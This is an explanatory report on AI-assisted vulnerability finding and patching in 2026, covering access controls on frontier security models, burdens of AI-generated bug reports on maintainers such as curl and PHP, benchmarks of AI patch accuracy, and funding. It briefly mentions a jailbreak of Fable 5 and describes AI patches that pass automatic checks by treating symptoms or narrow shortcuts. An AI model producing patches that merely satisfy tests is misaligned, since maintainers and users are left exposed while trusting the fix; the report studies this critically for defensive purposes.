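Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the government's letter gave no specific reason. The company believed officials were worried about a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same and that defenders relied on this ability daily. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases,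 but wanted a transparent legal process for doing so. Only the company's side is public in any detail, so the strength of the government's evidence is hard to judge.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations. Four days later Anthropic (2026) announced the end of the controls. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, but some of Glasswing's domestic and international members were still waiting for Mythos 5. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported that Commerce had dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments.

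### When access stops overnight

Suppose a German firm that makes hospital software has Mythos 5 scan every new version of its code and draft the patches. The scans stop on the night of 12 June. Staff then have to confirm the remaining findings by hand and write patches they had expected only to review. Disclosure deadlines still apply to any flaws the firm has reported in a library it uses, and attackers who use other models are unaffected.

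Switching models can take time if the old one is built deeply into the firm's tools. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, warned that companies might have to control every internal tool or automated agent that sends data to a restricted model, as well as any foreign employee's use of it. Anthropic's other models kept working, so a firm that had already tested one of them could continue at a lower standard. Woodward and Rogoyski also suggest negotiating guarantees of access and keeping an open-weight model, one that users can run themselves, in reserve. Kimi K3's exploit scores suggest it would be a poor substitute when a firm needs to prove that a serious flaw is real, but no government can switch off a copy the firm already has.

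Defenders probably lose access more often for less dramatic reasons. OpenAI found a fault in its verification process and removed Blue access from the affected individuals, who had to reapply with no guarantee of getting it back. On Anthropic's developer platform, an organisation that exceeds its tier's user limit loses the special access in every workspace until it removes someone. Providers also retire models, and OpenAI will withdraw GPT-5.5-Cyber from its developer interface on 1 February 2027.

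### Who is left out, and who gains

Small operators have the strongest complaint about who gets access first. A town's water utility is unlikely to meet a standard of 100 million people affected, and Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) reports that critical services have long lacked the money, staff and time for security. The utility mostly runs other people's software, so it does benefit when a large vendor in the programme fixes that software. This is a good reason to admit vendors first, but the utility still has to install the patches.

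The other response is to fund defenders. In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), OpenAI promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support, which it hopes defenders will use within six months. Defenders in the United States come first, with priority for utilities, local governments, small banks and open-source maintainers. OpenAI also began a pilot with MS-ISAC, a body through which American state and local organisations share information about threats.

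It is too early to know how much of this will reach them. OpenAI said that utilities serving over half the US population had taken part in one of its meetings, but Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* noted that the figure only measures attendance. A large part of the commitment is a discount on OpenAI's own products, which does not fund the staff needed to restart servers at night. Google's charitable arm has put $36 million into 35 clinics that give free hands-on help to more than 1,250 hospitals, school districts and utilities. That help is probably worth more to the smallest operators than a place in an access programme.

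Volunteer maintainers can now apply for the lowest tier at Anthropic and OpenAI, though they must have a paid plan and prove their identity. Since many are already overloaded, a model helps them mainly if they use it to check reports and write patches. In June Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need the best tools, far more than any programme has accepted.

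OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region, and Anthropic consults the US government on every application for its top tier. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that access has become a privilege that the developer's home country can withdraw within days, even from allies. They say businesses and government users in allied countries lost the two models in June with no contractual remedy. ITPro reported that OpenAI was working with authorities in Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and the EU, but that work concerned testing, evaluation and standards, and gave none of them a right to the models.

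Patches for widely used software reach every country, so a hospital in Kenya gains when Microsoft fixes Windows. Woodward and Rogoyski also concede that the danger is mostly in the future, because basic security failings still cause most successful intrusions. A country without access can therefore achieve a lot by installing patches promptly. But a Glasswing member has little reason to scan another country's tax system or health records software, which is where that country's national authority most needs a model of its own.

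Security vendors, by contrast, gain something to sell. CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks were among Glasswing's launch partners. OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network* invites vendors to "create differentiated offerings", and Zafran, a security company, advertised its selection for Anthropic's programme. Zafran argues that vendors who see flaws early can prepare ways to detect and block attacks before the flaws become public. Vendors can also offer products that bring a model's results to thousands of customers who would never pass the vetting. Anthropic approves each of these products separately, and customers cannot yet use them to give the model instructions.

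These are good reasons to admit vendors, but they do not justify admitting one vendor while excluding its competitor. Published criteria make such choices easier to justify. A penetration testing firm can now qualify for Anthropic's Red Team tier if it assigns CVE numbers, is a full member of FIRST, has a recent CVE credit or holds a recognised accreditation, and smaller firms can offer other evidence. Any firm can check whether it meets these criteria, which was not possible when Anthropic picked Glasswing's first members.

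### An admission test

Current vetting is fairly good at establishing who applicants are and whether they have permission to test a system. Assessors also need to know whether early access would lead to repairs.

| What to establish | Evidence to ask for | Reason to refuse or delay |
|---|---|---|
| Protective role: who becomes safer if this applicant has the model? | The software it maintains or the systems it runs, how many people depend on them, and written permission to test them | The applicant cannot name anyone it protects, or others already scan the same code |
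| Ability to fix: can it repair flaws as fast as it will find them? | Serious flaws confirmed, fixed and installed in each of the last six months; for other people's code, the maintainers' agreement to take reports | Its backlog is already growing |
| Security: can it protect both the model and the findings? | Named users, logins that a fake website cannot capture, controlled devices, usage logs, and separate restricted storage for unfixed flaws | Staff share accounts, or anyone in the company can read the findings |
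| Loss of access: what happens if the model is gone tonight? | Findings stored outside the provider's systems, a second model that staff have tried, and a record of a day's work without the first | The plan exists only on paper |

An applicant should get no access if it lacks a protective role or adequate security. If it struggles to fix flaws, that is a reason to limit its access. A vendor that confirms 20 serious flaws a month and fixes 25 can probably cope with a stronger model. If it fixes only 10, the assessor could at first let it use the model only to write patches and scan its most exposed product, then review the figures after three months. A vendor whose customers depend on the model for daily protection should not get access until it has a plan for losing it, but one that only scans occasionally need not wait.

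Other applicants would answer the same questions differently. A researcher who looks for flaws in open-source code but cannot change it should show that maintainers want the reports. A security vendor should show how many customers its product would protect, and how soon. A hospital that runs software bought from vendors usually has a clear protective role but little ability to change code, so direct access would mostly give it a list of flaws to keep secret. It would benefit more from a product that delivers tested fixes and from help installing them.

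## Turning model findings into reports that maintainers can use

Anyone with access to a strong model can quickly produce a long list of suspected flaws, often in code that others maintain. A maintainer may need hours or days to evaluate a single report, according to advice from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which supports Kubernetes and other open-source software for running online services. If the sender does more of the checking before reporting a flaw, the maintainer has more time for repairs.

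### From a suspected flaw to a report

The sender starts by reproducing the flaw in the real program. For the image library, that means building the current release, opening the crafted picture and confirming that the library writes past its memory. CNCF has seen demonstrations that don't compile, and others in which a model wrote code resembling the project's and attacked that instead. An imitation may lack a check that the real program makes earlier, so it proves very little. If the sender skips this step, the maintainers have to do it. Daubois (2026), in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*, explains that ruling out a false crash costs the team as much time as confirming a genuine one. (PHP is a programming language that runs a large share of the web.)

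Next, the sender searches the project's issue tracker, advisories and newest code for earlier reports and fixes. The sender also needs to search their own past reports. In November 2026 Anthropic lowered its count of reported flaws because many were duplicates of others it had found, so some maintainers had probably spent time on the same problem twice. The security firm Trail of Bits says in *Introducing Patch the Planet* that finding duplicates is the easiest part of triage to automate, since even simple AI tools are good at comparing a new report with the open ones. The PHP team also uses a model to spot reports that describe different symptoms of the same mistake.

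The sender then reassesses the severity. Trail of Bits found that models rate everything as critical unless given explicit guidance. The best guidance comes from the project's threat model, a document that sets out whom the software trusts and which attacks it should withstand. For example, if only an administrator can run a program, it is not a vulnerability that the administrator can use it to change system files.

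The Apache Software Foundation, which supports many open-source projects, invited them to write threat models before it scanned 230 code repositories with Mythos 5 in August. Teams responsible for more than 180 repositories signed up. The foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* reports that scans with a reviewed threat model cost about a fifth less, because the model did less work rediscovering deliberate design decisions. Apache also orders its reports by how soon a maintainer should fix each problem, given how people use the software. Without this ordering, maintainers have to read every report marked "critical" to find the few that really are critical.

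The written report should be short. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, mentioned one of 736 lines in *Daniel's week* (27 December 2025), his weekly email. The PHP team works fastest with the smallest script that triggers the problem, the exact version and settings, and a clear statement of the impact. Daubois says reporters neglect the impact most often, although it decides the severity. An invented report on the image library could be as brief as this:

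| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Flaw | Version 3.2 reserves memory using the picture's stated size, then copies every pixel in the file without checking that they fit |
| Proof | Build 3.2 on Linux with default settings and open the attached 300-byte picture; the memory checker reports a write past the end |
| Impact | Anyone who can upload a picture to a website that uses the library controls the bytes written, and in testing could redirect the program; suggested severity: high |
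| Earlier reports | None found; the newest code has the same fault |
| Suggested fix | Two added lines that reject such pictures; the project's tests still pass |
| Contact | The name and email address of the person who reproduced the flaw |

A specific title saves maintainers time. Anthropic's public list includes a flaw in FreeRDP, the remote desktop program, under the title "Heap-buffer-overflow in sanitizer_common_interceptors.inc:827". That file belongs to the testing tool, not to FreeRDP. Another FreeRDP entry, "Opus audio decode resizes wrong stream, overflows output", describes the faulty operation, which gives maintainers somewhere to start.

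CNCF asks senders to test any fix they suggest, and accepts that maintainers may write a different one. An untested fix can do harm. For example, the patch proposed in one report that curl received in November would have created the vulnerability the report described.

A named person should read the whole report before sending it, and then answer questions about it. CNCF advises against filing reports automatically, and thinks a flaw that the finder won't personally follow up is probably not worth the maintainer's time. If nobody is responsible for the report, a maintainer who asks whether the crash needs an unusual setting may get no reply, or several more pages of model output. Anthropic's disclosure policy also requires clear labels showing when a report began with AI and where any suggested patch came from.

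Finally, a sender with many findings agrees with the maintainers on how quickly to send them, because one email full of findings can use up a volunteer's free time for months. Anthropic promises to try to agree on a pace before it sends many findings to any one project, except for flaws that attackers are already exploiting.

### Three ways to divide the checking

Anthropic leaves much of the checking to six outside security firms, which also write the reports. Some maintainers asked for the raw findings, and by 22 May Anthropic had sent them 1,129 unvetted reports, 175 of which Claude had rated high or critical. Raw findings can suit a project with its own tools, because its maintainers know the threat model better than an outside firm does and hear about the flaw sooner.

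Anthropic began direct reporting as a favour to maintainers who asked for it, but by November it accounted for 63% of all reports. The company's policy says that a human researcher has generally reviewed and confirmed every finding it reports. That can be true only if Anthropic's own staff checked most of the direct reports, and its dashboard doesn't show how many they checked.

OpenAI and Trail of Bits have engineers work directly with software projects. Each engagement begins with a conversation about what the maintainers need, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026). Engineers from Trail of Bits then search the code with OpenAI's models, check every finding by hand, and write patches in the form the maintainers prefer. The maintainers still decide which patches to accept and how to disclose the flaws.

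In its first week the programme covered 19 projects. Trail of Bits filed 51 public issues, 19 of which were soon closed with a fix. It also submitted 64 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code), and maintainers had merged 37 of them. These numbers are a poor measure of flaws fixed, because some of the changes added tests or features and many security reports were still private. The maintainers of aiohttp, a Python library for web programs, gave a better sign when they received a group of private reports and merged all eight fixes within hours.

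A later, undated tally from Trail of Bits lists 2,055 issues across 72 codebases. Engineers had written patches for 679 of them, and maintainers had accepted 472. So about 23% of the issues had a merged fix, roughly twice the share of Anthropic's reports with a known patch. The comparison somewhat favours Patch the Planet, because its projects applied to join and its issues may include ordinary bugs. Maintainers had accepted about 70% of the patches, and most of the issues without a merged fix had no patch, which suggests that the programme's greatest need is more time from engineers.

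The PHP security team, made up of volunteers and developers paid by the PHP Foundation, has to handle every report it receives. Between 1 July and 14 October, it published 15 CVEs and closed 106 reports that were duplicates, could not be reproduced or did not describe vulnerabilities, but it still had a backlog. If each CVE came from one report, about one in eight of these reports described a new vulnerability.

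The team uses OpenAI's Daybreak Red to trace a proof of concept through PHP's code, test whether the claimed impact is real, and suggest which reports to read first. A person makes every decision, and someone tries to reproduce each analysis before the team passes it on. The team also publishes a list of what it does not count as a vulnerability, such as problems that appear only in non-standard builds. Some reports it rejects still lead to work that makes PHP more robust.

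| | Anthropic | Patch the Planet | PHP security team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks the finding | An outside firm, or no independent reviewer for direct reports | Trail of Bits engineers | The team that receives the report |
| Who writes the fix | Mostly the maintainers, sometimes starting from a suggested patch | Engineers or maintainers | Team members write or review every patch |
| Published results | 5,087 reports, 629 known patches | 2,055 issues, 472 merged patches | 15 CVEs, 106 closed reports |
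| What limits it | Reviewers' and maintainers' time | Engineers' time, normally one week per project | The time of a small team |

Maintainers quoted on the Trail of Bits site were delighted with Patch the Planet, and several compared its reports favourably with other AI-written reports they receive. Companies select which comments to publish, but the maintainers agree that the correct proofs, realistic severity ratings and patches that needed little change were useful. One also said it would take a while to get through all the findings.

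Having an engineer bring patches is the best of the three arrangements for a small project, but the hardest to extend to thousands of projects. None of the three removes the need for rules like PHP's, because strangers with their own models will keep sending reports.

### What happened at curl

curl has an estimated 30 billion installations, and Stenberg has described the changes in its security reports almost week by week. From April 2019 the project paid people for valid reports through HackerOne, a company that runs such schemes. As Stenberg (2026) recounted in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, the rewards came to more than $100,000 and the programme produced 87 confirmed vulnerabilities.

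Bug bounties also gave people a reason to submit whatever a chatbot produced. Junk reports to curl intensified during 2025. In a week when all twelve HackerOne submissions proved invalid, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in *Daniel's week* (20 December 2025) that he seemed to have done nothing but handle security reports. curl stopped paying for reports on 31 January 2026 and moved reporting to GitHub. The move turned out to be a mistake, and *curl security moves again* (Stenberg, 2026) announced a return to HackerOne from 1 March, still without rewards.

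The junk reports then practically disappeared, but the total number of reports kept rising. Stenberg (2026) called this *High-Quality Chaos*. By May curl was receiving more than one report a day, about twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024, according to his *curl up 2026 summary*.

Ending the payments may have helped, but better models probably did more. According to daily.dev's summary of *High-Quality Chaos*, people from dozens of other large projects, including the Linux kernel and Firefox, described the same trend in a poll. The summary puts the share of curl reports confirmed as vulnerabilities at about 15 or 16% in April.

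Results vary a good deal between weeks and batches. Those in the table come from Stenberg's weekly emails, including those of 11 April and 12 June 2026, and from *curl on OSS-Scanner*, his account of Anthropic's free scanning service.

| Reports to curl | Number | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| HackerOne, week to 20 December 2025 | 12 | 0 |
| HackerOne, week to 27 December 2025 | 9 | 1 |
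| All reports, week to 11 April 2026 | 7 | 1 |
| Patch the Planet, one engineer's week, by 12 June 2026 | 22 | 1 so far |
| Anthropic's scanner, 5 November 2026 | 45 | 5 |

In every row of the table, most reports failed to describe a vulnerability. Many of the December failures were nonsense, but 36 of the 40 reports that curl rejected as vulnerabilities in November described real bugs. Of the other four, three described no bug and one was the report that had the problem backwards. All five confirmed flaws were of low severity. curl had also raised its standard for calling something a vulnerability, so it might have confirmed more of the same batch in the spring. VulnCheck's lower count of reports, mentioned earlier, dates from when curl was still assessing the batch.

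Stenberg thought the scanner's reports were of high quality but too long, and that the scanner classified bugs as vulnerabilities far too readily. Some suggested patches were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to work through the report and write the fix. Eleven of the bugs were still open when he wrote about them, and he was considering whether curl should stay in the programme if the findings remained so trivial.

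Serious flaws turn up among the trivial ones. In October curl prepared a release with fixes for 22 vulnerabilities, including one of high severity, a rating it had given only twice since 2021. In April it had expected close to 50 vulnerabilities for the whole of 2026, but by November it had confirmed 81. Many people suggest ignoring AI-written reports, and Stenberg tells them that doing so would have left users exposed to those flaws.

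The maintainers were still exhausted. They refused vulnerability reports throughout July and spent the month on new features, documentation and holidays. Since 26 October they have asked people to report low- or medium-severity flaws in public, where anyone can help assess and fix them. Stenberg acknowledged that this gives attackers more time to exploit those flaws, but the maintainers saw no other way to cope.

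### Why better reports can mean more work

Suppose a project receives 100 reports and a maintainer spends two hours reviewing each one. The review takes 200 hours however many reports are real. That works out to 13.3 hours per real flaw if 15 are real, and 2.2 hours if 90 are. In the second case, maintainers confirm six times as many flaws in the same time.

But real flaws also need fixes. The table adds an assumed six hours to fix and test each one.

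| Illustrative case | 15 real flaws | 90 real flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Review of 100 reports | 200 hours | 200 hours |
| Review per real flaw | 13.3 hours | 2.2 hours |
| Fixing | 90 hours | 540 hours |
| Total | 290 hours | 740 hours |

A volunteer with ten hours a week would need 29 weeks for the first batch and 74 for the second. This is largely why curl's maintainers found accurate reports harder to handle than bad ones, which they could close without having to fix a bug.

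Shorter reports with working proofs reduce review time. If they cut it to half an hour per report, the second batch needs 590 hours instead of 740. Most of the remaining time goes to fixing, and only patches that maintainers can accept with few changes would substantially reduce it.

The review time per real finding also depends on what counts as real. At two hours each, the 45 scanner reports would have taken curl's maintainers 90 hours to review. That is 18 hours per confirmed vulnerability, but only 2.2 hours per genuine problem, because 41 of the reports identified a bug of some kind. Anthropic's figure of 94.2% real findings is close to the second measure. Senders who want to know whether their reports are useful should ask the maintainers how many led to a change they were glad to make.

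### Sending findings slowly or all at once

The maintainers who asked Anthropic to slow down wanted more time to design patches, and pacing can give them that.

Suppose a project has 45 minor findings waiting and its maintainers can spend ten hours a week on review. If each report takes two hours, they will review five a week and finish in nine weeks, whether the reports arrive together or in weekly batches of five. But under Anthropic's 2027 timetable, flaws this minor become public after 45 days. If all 45 reports arrive on one day, the maintainers will have reviewed only about 32 by then. With weekly batches, the 45 days start when each batch arrives, so the maintainers have time to review every report before its deadline.

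Pacing reports also protects maintainers. If a maintainer gives up, the project loses someone who understands the code, and no model provider can replace that person quickly. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* and other posts from the period, Stenberg (2026) described almost immediate relief when curl stopped taking reports in July. No emergency followed, and no worried company bought a support contract, but he admitted that nobody yet knew whether attackers had benefited from the pause. A quiet month at one well-tested project is weak evidence that other projects can safely pause reports.

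The main argument against pacing is VulnCheck's warning that somebody else, perhaps an attacker, may find the flaws in the meantime. Stenberg similarly argued that if curl hadn't asked for the 45 scanner reports, other people would probably have found the same problems and reported them one by one. Holding findings back may therefore save maintainers less work than it seems to.

Maintainers who get all the reports at once can also choose what to do first. They may see that ten reports have a common cause and fix them with one change, or remove an old feature that accounts for half the list. If they get only five reports a week, they might patch each symptom separately. And if the sender has misjudged how severe a flaw is, the most important one could take weeks to reach them.

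Much of the delay has nothing to do with maintainers' wishes. By November Anthropic's reviewers had confirmed 6,009 findings, but the company had sent only 1,862 reports through that route. Some of the rest were duplicates or flaws that nobody would fix. Anthropic says many others were delayed because it and its partners had limited capacity.

Sending serious flaws immediately is much easier to justify than sending everything. A confirmed flaw that lets strangers take over a server should reach the maintainers the day the sender finishes checking it, even if that exceeds the agreed rate of reports. For minor findings, the sender could privately share a list that gives the file, type of mistake and estimated severity of each on one line. The maintainers could then request full reports in the order that suits them. Reading 45 lines would take perhaps an hour, and they could spot common causes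 before anyone wrote a patch.

Such a list of findings needs an end date, or the sender could withhold them for years. If a project cannot finish the list by then, the sender should offer an engineer to work on the fixes before sending more reports.

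## Writing, testing and paying for the fix

A researcher can report a flaw with one input that makes the program misbehave, but the fix has to work for every input that could trigger the flaw, including ones nobody has tried, without disturbing the rest of the program. Writing that fix usually takes more work than finding the flaw, and AI models are still much less reliable at it.

### What a fix has to achieve

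A program often crashes far from the mistake that caused the crash. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from mruby, a compact version of the Ruby programming language. One part of mruby translates a script into simple instructions, and another part runs them. When a script passes 15 or more values to a function, the first part should pack them into a list. Because of one wrong number, it sometimes did not, and the second part then treated a single value as a list and read memory it should not have. An AI agent added a check where the program crashed. This stopped the reported attack, but a similar command could still trigger the fault, and some scripts could still silently produce wrong answers. mruby's developers instead corrected the packing rule.

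A fix also has to cover variants of the flaw. If the image library has one routine for still pictures and another for animated ones, and both copy pixels unsafely, patching only the first leaves the second vulnerable and shows attackers what to look for.

The corrected library then has to keep working for every program that includes it, and some of those programs may depend on behaviour the maintainers never intended. Finally, someone has to adapt the fix for older versions that people still use, which is called backporting. Two added lines may fix version 3.2 but not version 2.8, where the library reserves memory in a different file, so each old version may need its own patch and tests. Trail of Bits uses Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to cut this work from days to hours per fix, and people review the patches.

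### From a draft to an accepted patch

Most AI patching tools work in a loop of editing and testing. In *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026), the agent starts with the crash report and the source code of the 20 functions the system ranks as most relevant. After each edit, a checking program compiles the project, replays the original attack and runs the project's existing tests. If a check fails, the agent receives the error and tries again, for up to 150 turns. The run ends when a patch passes all three checks.

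Those checks are necessary but easy to satisfy. A patch that made the image library refuse any file of exactly 300 bytes would pass them, because the picture in the bug report is that size. Shortcuts in real patches are subtler, and a project's existing tests seldom catch them.

The next step is therefore to look for ways around the patch. One method is fuzzing, feeding a program many altered inputs to see what breaks. Shen and colleagues fuzzed each flawed program for ten minutes with a tool that stays close to the path of the original attack, and found a median of 33 further inputs that triggered the same flaw. Ten minutes of broader fuzzing added a median of four. The three best agents had stopped more than 97% of the original attacks, but only 76 to 82% of their patches also withstood the extra inputs.

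A patch also needs testing on harmless inputs, because it can stop an attack by breaking a feature. Shen and colleagues compared each patched program's output with that of a version they had repaired by hand. Outside a study, nobody has such a version yet, so a maintainer must judge whether a change in output means the patch broke something or is part of the fix.

Producing several patches and choosing among them also helps. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) reports that a model choosing from several agents' patches generally did at least as well as the best single agent. Three candidates were enough, and more added cost without reliably improving the results.

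Google combines most of these steps for its Chrome browser. According to Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026), one agent drafts several fixes, a second criticises them and others write tests for the systems Chrome runs on. A developer then reviews the result. Chrome's developers fixed 1,072 security bugs in versions 149 and 150, more than in the previous 23 versions combined. Google doesn't say how many of the AI drafts needed rewriting, so the total is better evidence of speed than of the drafts' quality.

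A good report helps an agent mostly with the easier part of fixing a vulnerability, which is stopping the attack. Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, gave an agent instructions for building and testing C and C++ projects. The share of attacks it stopped rose from 72% to 92%, but the share of patches that passed tests written by the projects' own developers rose only from 28% to 36%.

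### How often AI patches are right

The largest test before 2026 was the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' systems worked without human help on flaws that the organisers had planted in real open-source software. Together they found 54 of the 63 flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Early coverage, including Cybersecurity Dive's, gave 77% and 61% because DARPA had first counted 70 flaws. The average task cost about $152.

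Patch accuracy varied widely between teams. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, found that about 84% of the winning system's patches were accurate, compared with 32% and 23% for two other finalists. One team scored 100%. It fuzzed each patched program for five minutes before submitting, but the researchers thought its strict filtering and the particular flaws it patched also helped explain the result. They then gave the same flaws to Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, using a model from early 2025. Human reviewers judged 20 of the 53 patches that passed every automatic check to be wrong.

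Team Atlanta, whose system won the competition, repeated that exercise in February 2026 with ten combinations of newer models and agents. Its members read all 630 patches. The best combinations correctly fixed about 45 of the 63 flaws, up from 33 with the older model, but about a fifth of the patches that passed the automatic checks were wrong. Among 145 wrong patches, the most common fault was changing the program's normal behaviour (55 cases), followed by treating the symptom instead of the cause (38).

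Three later studies set harder tests.

| Study | Flaws | Original attack stopped | Patch judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 63 planted flaws | | About 71%, best combinations |
| Shen and colleagues | 213 past flaws moved into newer code | 97%, best agent | 59%, best agent |
| Le and colleagues | 112 past bugs | 90%, best model | 61%, best model |
| 1Password | 6 recent, complex flaws | | 26%, average of two models |

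Shen and colleagues chose flaws whose cause lay outside the functions named in the crash report. They also altered the surrounding code to make it harder for agents to score well by recalling published fixes. On an older set of public flaws, about a quarter of agents' patches had closely matched the fixes that developers had already published. Of the 213 tasks, 67 were not solved by any of the 11 agents.

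Le and colleagues checked patches against the tests that developers had added with their own fixes. Across three generations of Claude models, the share of attacks stopped rose from 78% to 90%, and the share of patches passing the developers' tests rose from 44% to 61%. A secure patch can fail these tests if it handles some input differently from how the developers wanted. The 61% therefore measures the share of patches that a project would accept unchanged.

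The lowest figure comes from 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026). The password manager company analysed 6,080 patches for six flaws that each needed changes in several places. Of these patches, 54% left the flaw open, added a new one or both, and 20% fixed the flaw but changed unrelated behaviour, which leaves about 26% that were clean fixes. The share of clean fixes rose to 31% with carefully vetted guidance and fell to 15% with wrong guidance about the cause or the remedy, so a confident but mistaken report can do harm.

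Trail of Bits objected that this benchmark misrepresents AI patching. It published data from its own work and two tools, one for developing patches and one for finding what those patches break. Trail of Bits has an interest in the question because it is OpenAI's partner in Patch the Planet, but its criticism has some merit. Six difficult flaws cannot represent ordinary ones, and 1Password has since acknowledged that its cost limits and default settings may have limited the agents' performance.

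The results are reasonably consistent if the difficulty of the flaws explains most of the spread. Models now routinely fix a missing check near the crash, but agents still often fail to fix a fault that starts in one component and surfaces in another. None of these studies tested Mythos 5 or GPT-6 Astra, which probably do better. But an agent that stops nearly every attack it sees can still be wrong in a third of cases, so passing automatic checks is not enough to justify shipping a patch.

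Maintainers' decisions are a second kind of evidence. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) found that GitHub projects merged 68% of 252 security-related changes that coding agents proposed to Python code, and 57% of 447 proposed to TypeScript code. Rabbi and Turzo (2026), in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, examined 675 such proposals and found that some introduced new weaknesses, including path traversal, which lets an attacker reach files outside the intended folder. A merge therefore shows that a project wanted a change, but it is weaker evidence of safety than a test. In Patch the Planet, where engineers check the patches first, the roughly 30% of patches that maintainers had not merged were still open, and none were listed as rejected.

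Google's patching agent, CodeMender, has moved from a research project to a regular service. When Google DeepMind (2025) introduced it, open-source projects had accepted 72 of its fixes in six months. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) explains that, since July 2026, Google has connected CodeMender to OSS-Fuzz, its free fuzzing service for open-source software. When OSS-Fuzz finds a memory flaw in an enrolled C or C++ project, CodeMender tries to trace the cause and attaches a patch to the report. Google engineers review the patches during the trial period. Projects can opt out, and Google sends nothing to those that ban AI-written code. This design suits maintainers because fuzzing produces almost no false alarms and the report includes a tested fix. The announcement gave no acceptance rate, so it is unclear how much time the service saves them.

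### Who decides when a fix breaks something

PHP's `range()` function makes a list running from one value to another. Le and colleagues describe a flaw that crashed PHP if a programmer called the function with a number and an empty list. A cautious patch could make the function reject a number paired with a list or text. This would stop the crash and pass all of PHP's earlier tests. But PHP deliberately lets programmers pair a number with a digit written as text, so the patch would have broken every website that did so. PHP's developers kept the feature and added a test for it.

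Sometimes the right fix removes a feature. One flaw in Team Atlanta's test was a variant of a notorious vulnerability in Log4j, a Java library that programs use to record events. The library could fetch data from outside addresses named in a log message. Many agents restricted which kinds of address it would accept. The safe fix was to disable the lookup entirely, even if that broke programs that used it.

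In both cases the decision depends on what the project has promised its users and how much disruption they will tolerate. The code contains very little of that information. Suppose some old hospital scanners write the wrong height into their pictures, and the image library has always opened these files anyway. A strict size check would make the scans unreadable. The maintainers could accept that, reserve enough memory for the pixels present, or add a setting for old files. They will get the complaints and will have to support the chosen behaviour for years.

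An AI provider has no authority to make this choice and no duty to deal with its consequences. It could publish its own repaired copy of the library, but then it would have to maintain that copy, and users would have two versions to choose between. Distributors and operators can choose differently for the copies they control, but they would face similar problems. The provider can help by offering two patches and listing what each would break. If the maintainers choose the slower or less complete one, the provider can explain why it disagrees, but it cannot overrule them.

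### What the money buys

AI providers find it easiest to give away use of their own models, but model time is the cheapest part of a fix. In 1Password's study, each attempt at a patch cost $2.11 with one model and $2.81 with the other. About one attempt in four produced a clean patch, so each clean patch cost between $8 and $11 in model time. Somebody also has to review the attempts to find the clean one. If each review took two hours at $100 an hour, reviewing would cost about $770 per clean patch.

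The main sources of support therefore differ in usefulness as well as in size.

| Source | What it buys | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's credits for Glasswing members, up to $100 million | Model use | Until members spend them |
| Linux Foundation grant | Staff and tools for open-source projects | Six months for the PHP post |
| Sovereign Tech Agency | A security audit of PHP's core | One audit, in 2025 |
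| Patch the Planet | An engineer who brings patches; a ChatGPT Pro subscription | One week; six months |
| CodeMender with OSS-Fuzz | Draft patches, with review by Google engineers | The review lasts for the trial period |

The Linux Foundation, which supports many large open-source projects, announced its grant in March 2026. Two of its security initiatives, Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), manage the money. Google says it and several other donors together gave Alpha-Omega $12.5 million to help maintainers respond to vulnerability reports.

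The PHP Foundation used its share to fund a full-time security post for six months, held by Volker Dusch, one of the managers of PHP's 8.5 release. His job is to help the wider community of PHP projects sort reports, act as a go-between for researchers and maintainers in urgent cases, and find solutions for projects that nobody maintains any more. The Drupal Association, whose website software runs on PHP, received a similar grant. The Sovereign Tech Agency, a German public body, helped differently by paying for the audit. An audit identifies a project's problems at one moment but doesn't provide anyone to handle later reports.

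Companies that use open-source software have also begun to organise. Poireault (2026), in *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*, counted five large efforts announced between May and July. IBM and Red Hat's Lightwell, backed by $5 billion, focuses on the package versions that Red Hat's business customers run. Akrites, from the Linux Foundation, offers a central clearing house for reports and a team that responds to security incidents. The other three are Athena, from the software supplier Chainguard; OSERA, for the financial industry; and the Open Secure AI Alliance, which NVIDIA introduced. All five aim to use AI to speed up repairs. In September the oldest was about four months old, so it was too early to judge them by their fixes.

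If a coalition repairs the image library only in the packages its customers receive, everyone else who uses the library still has the flaw. A patch that the maintainers accept into the official version protects other users too, and the coalition doesn't have to reapply it to every new release.

### Who should pay for the work

One view is that AI providers should pay for fixes because their scanning creates the work. A provider decides when to scan a project, how many reports to send and when to publish, and it gains customers and publicity from the results. The maintainers did not ask for any of this. If providers had to pay for each report they sent, they would also have a stronger reason to remove duplicates and trivial bugs first.

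Reviewing and fixing the reported flaws looks affordable. At $100 an hour, reviewing all 5,087 of Anthropic's reports would cost about $1 million if each took two hours. Fixing the 4,458 that had no known patch in November would cost at most $2.7 million if each took six hours. These are rough assumptions, and a hard flaw can take weeks, but even several times the total would be far below the $100 million in credits.

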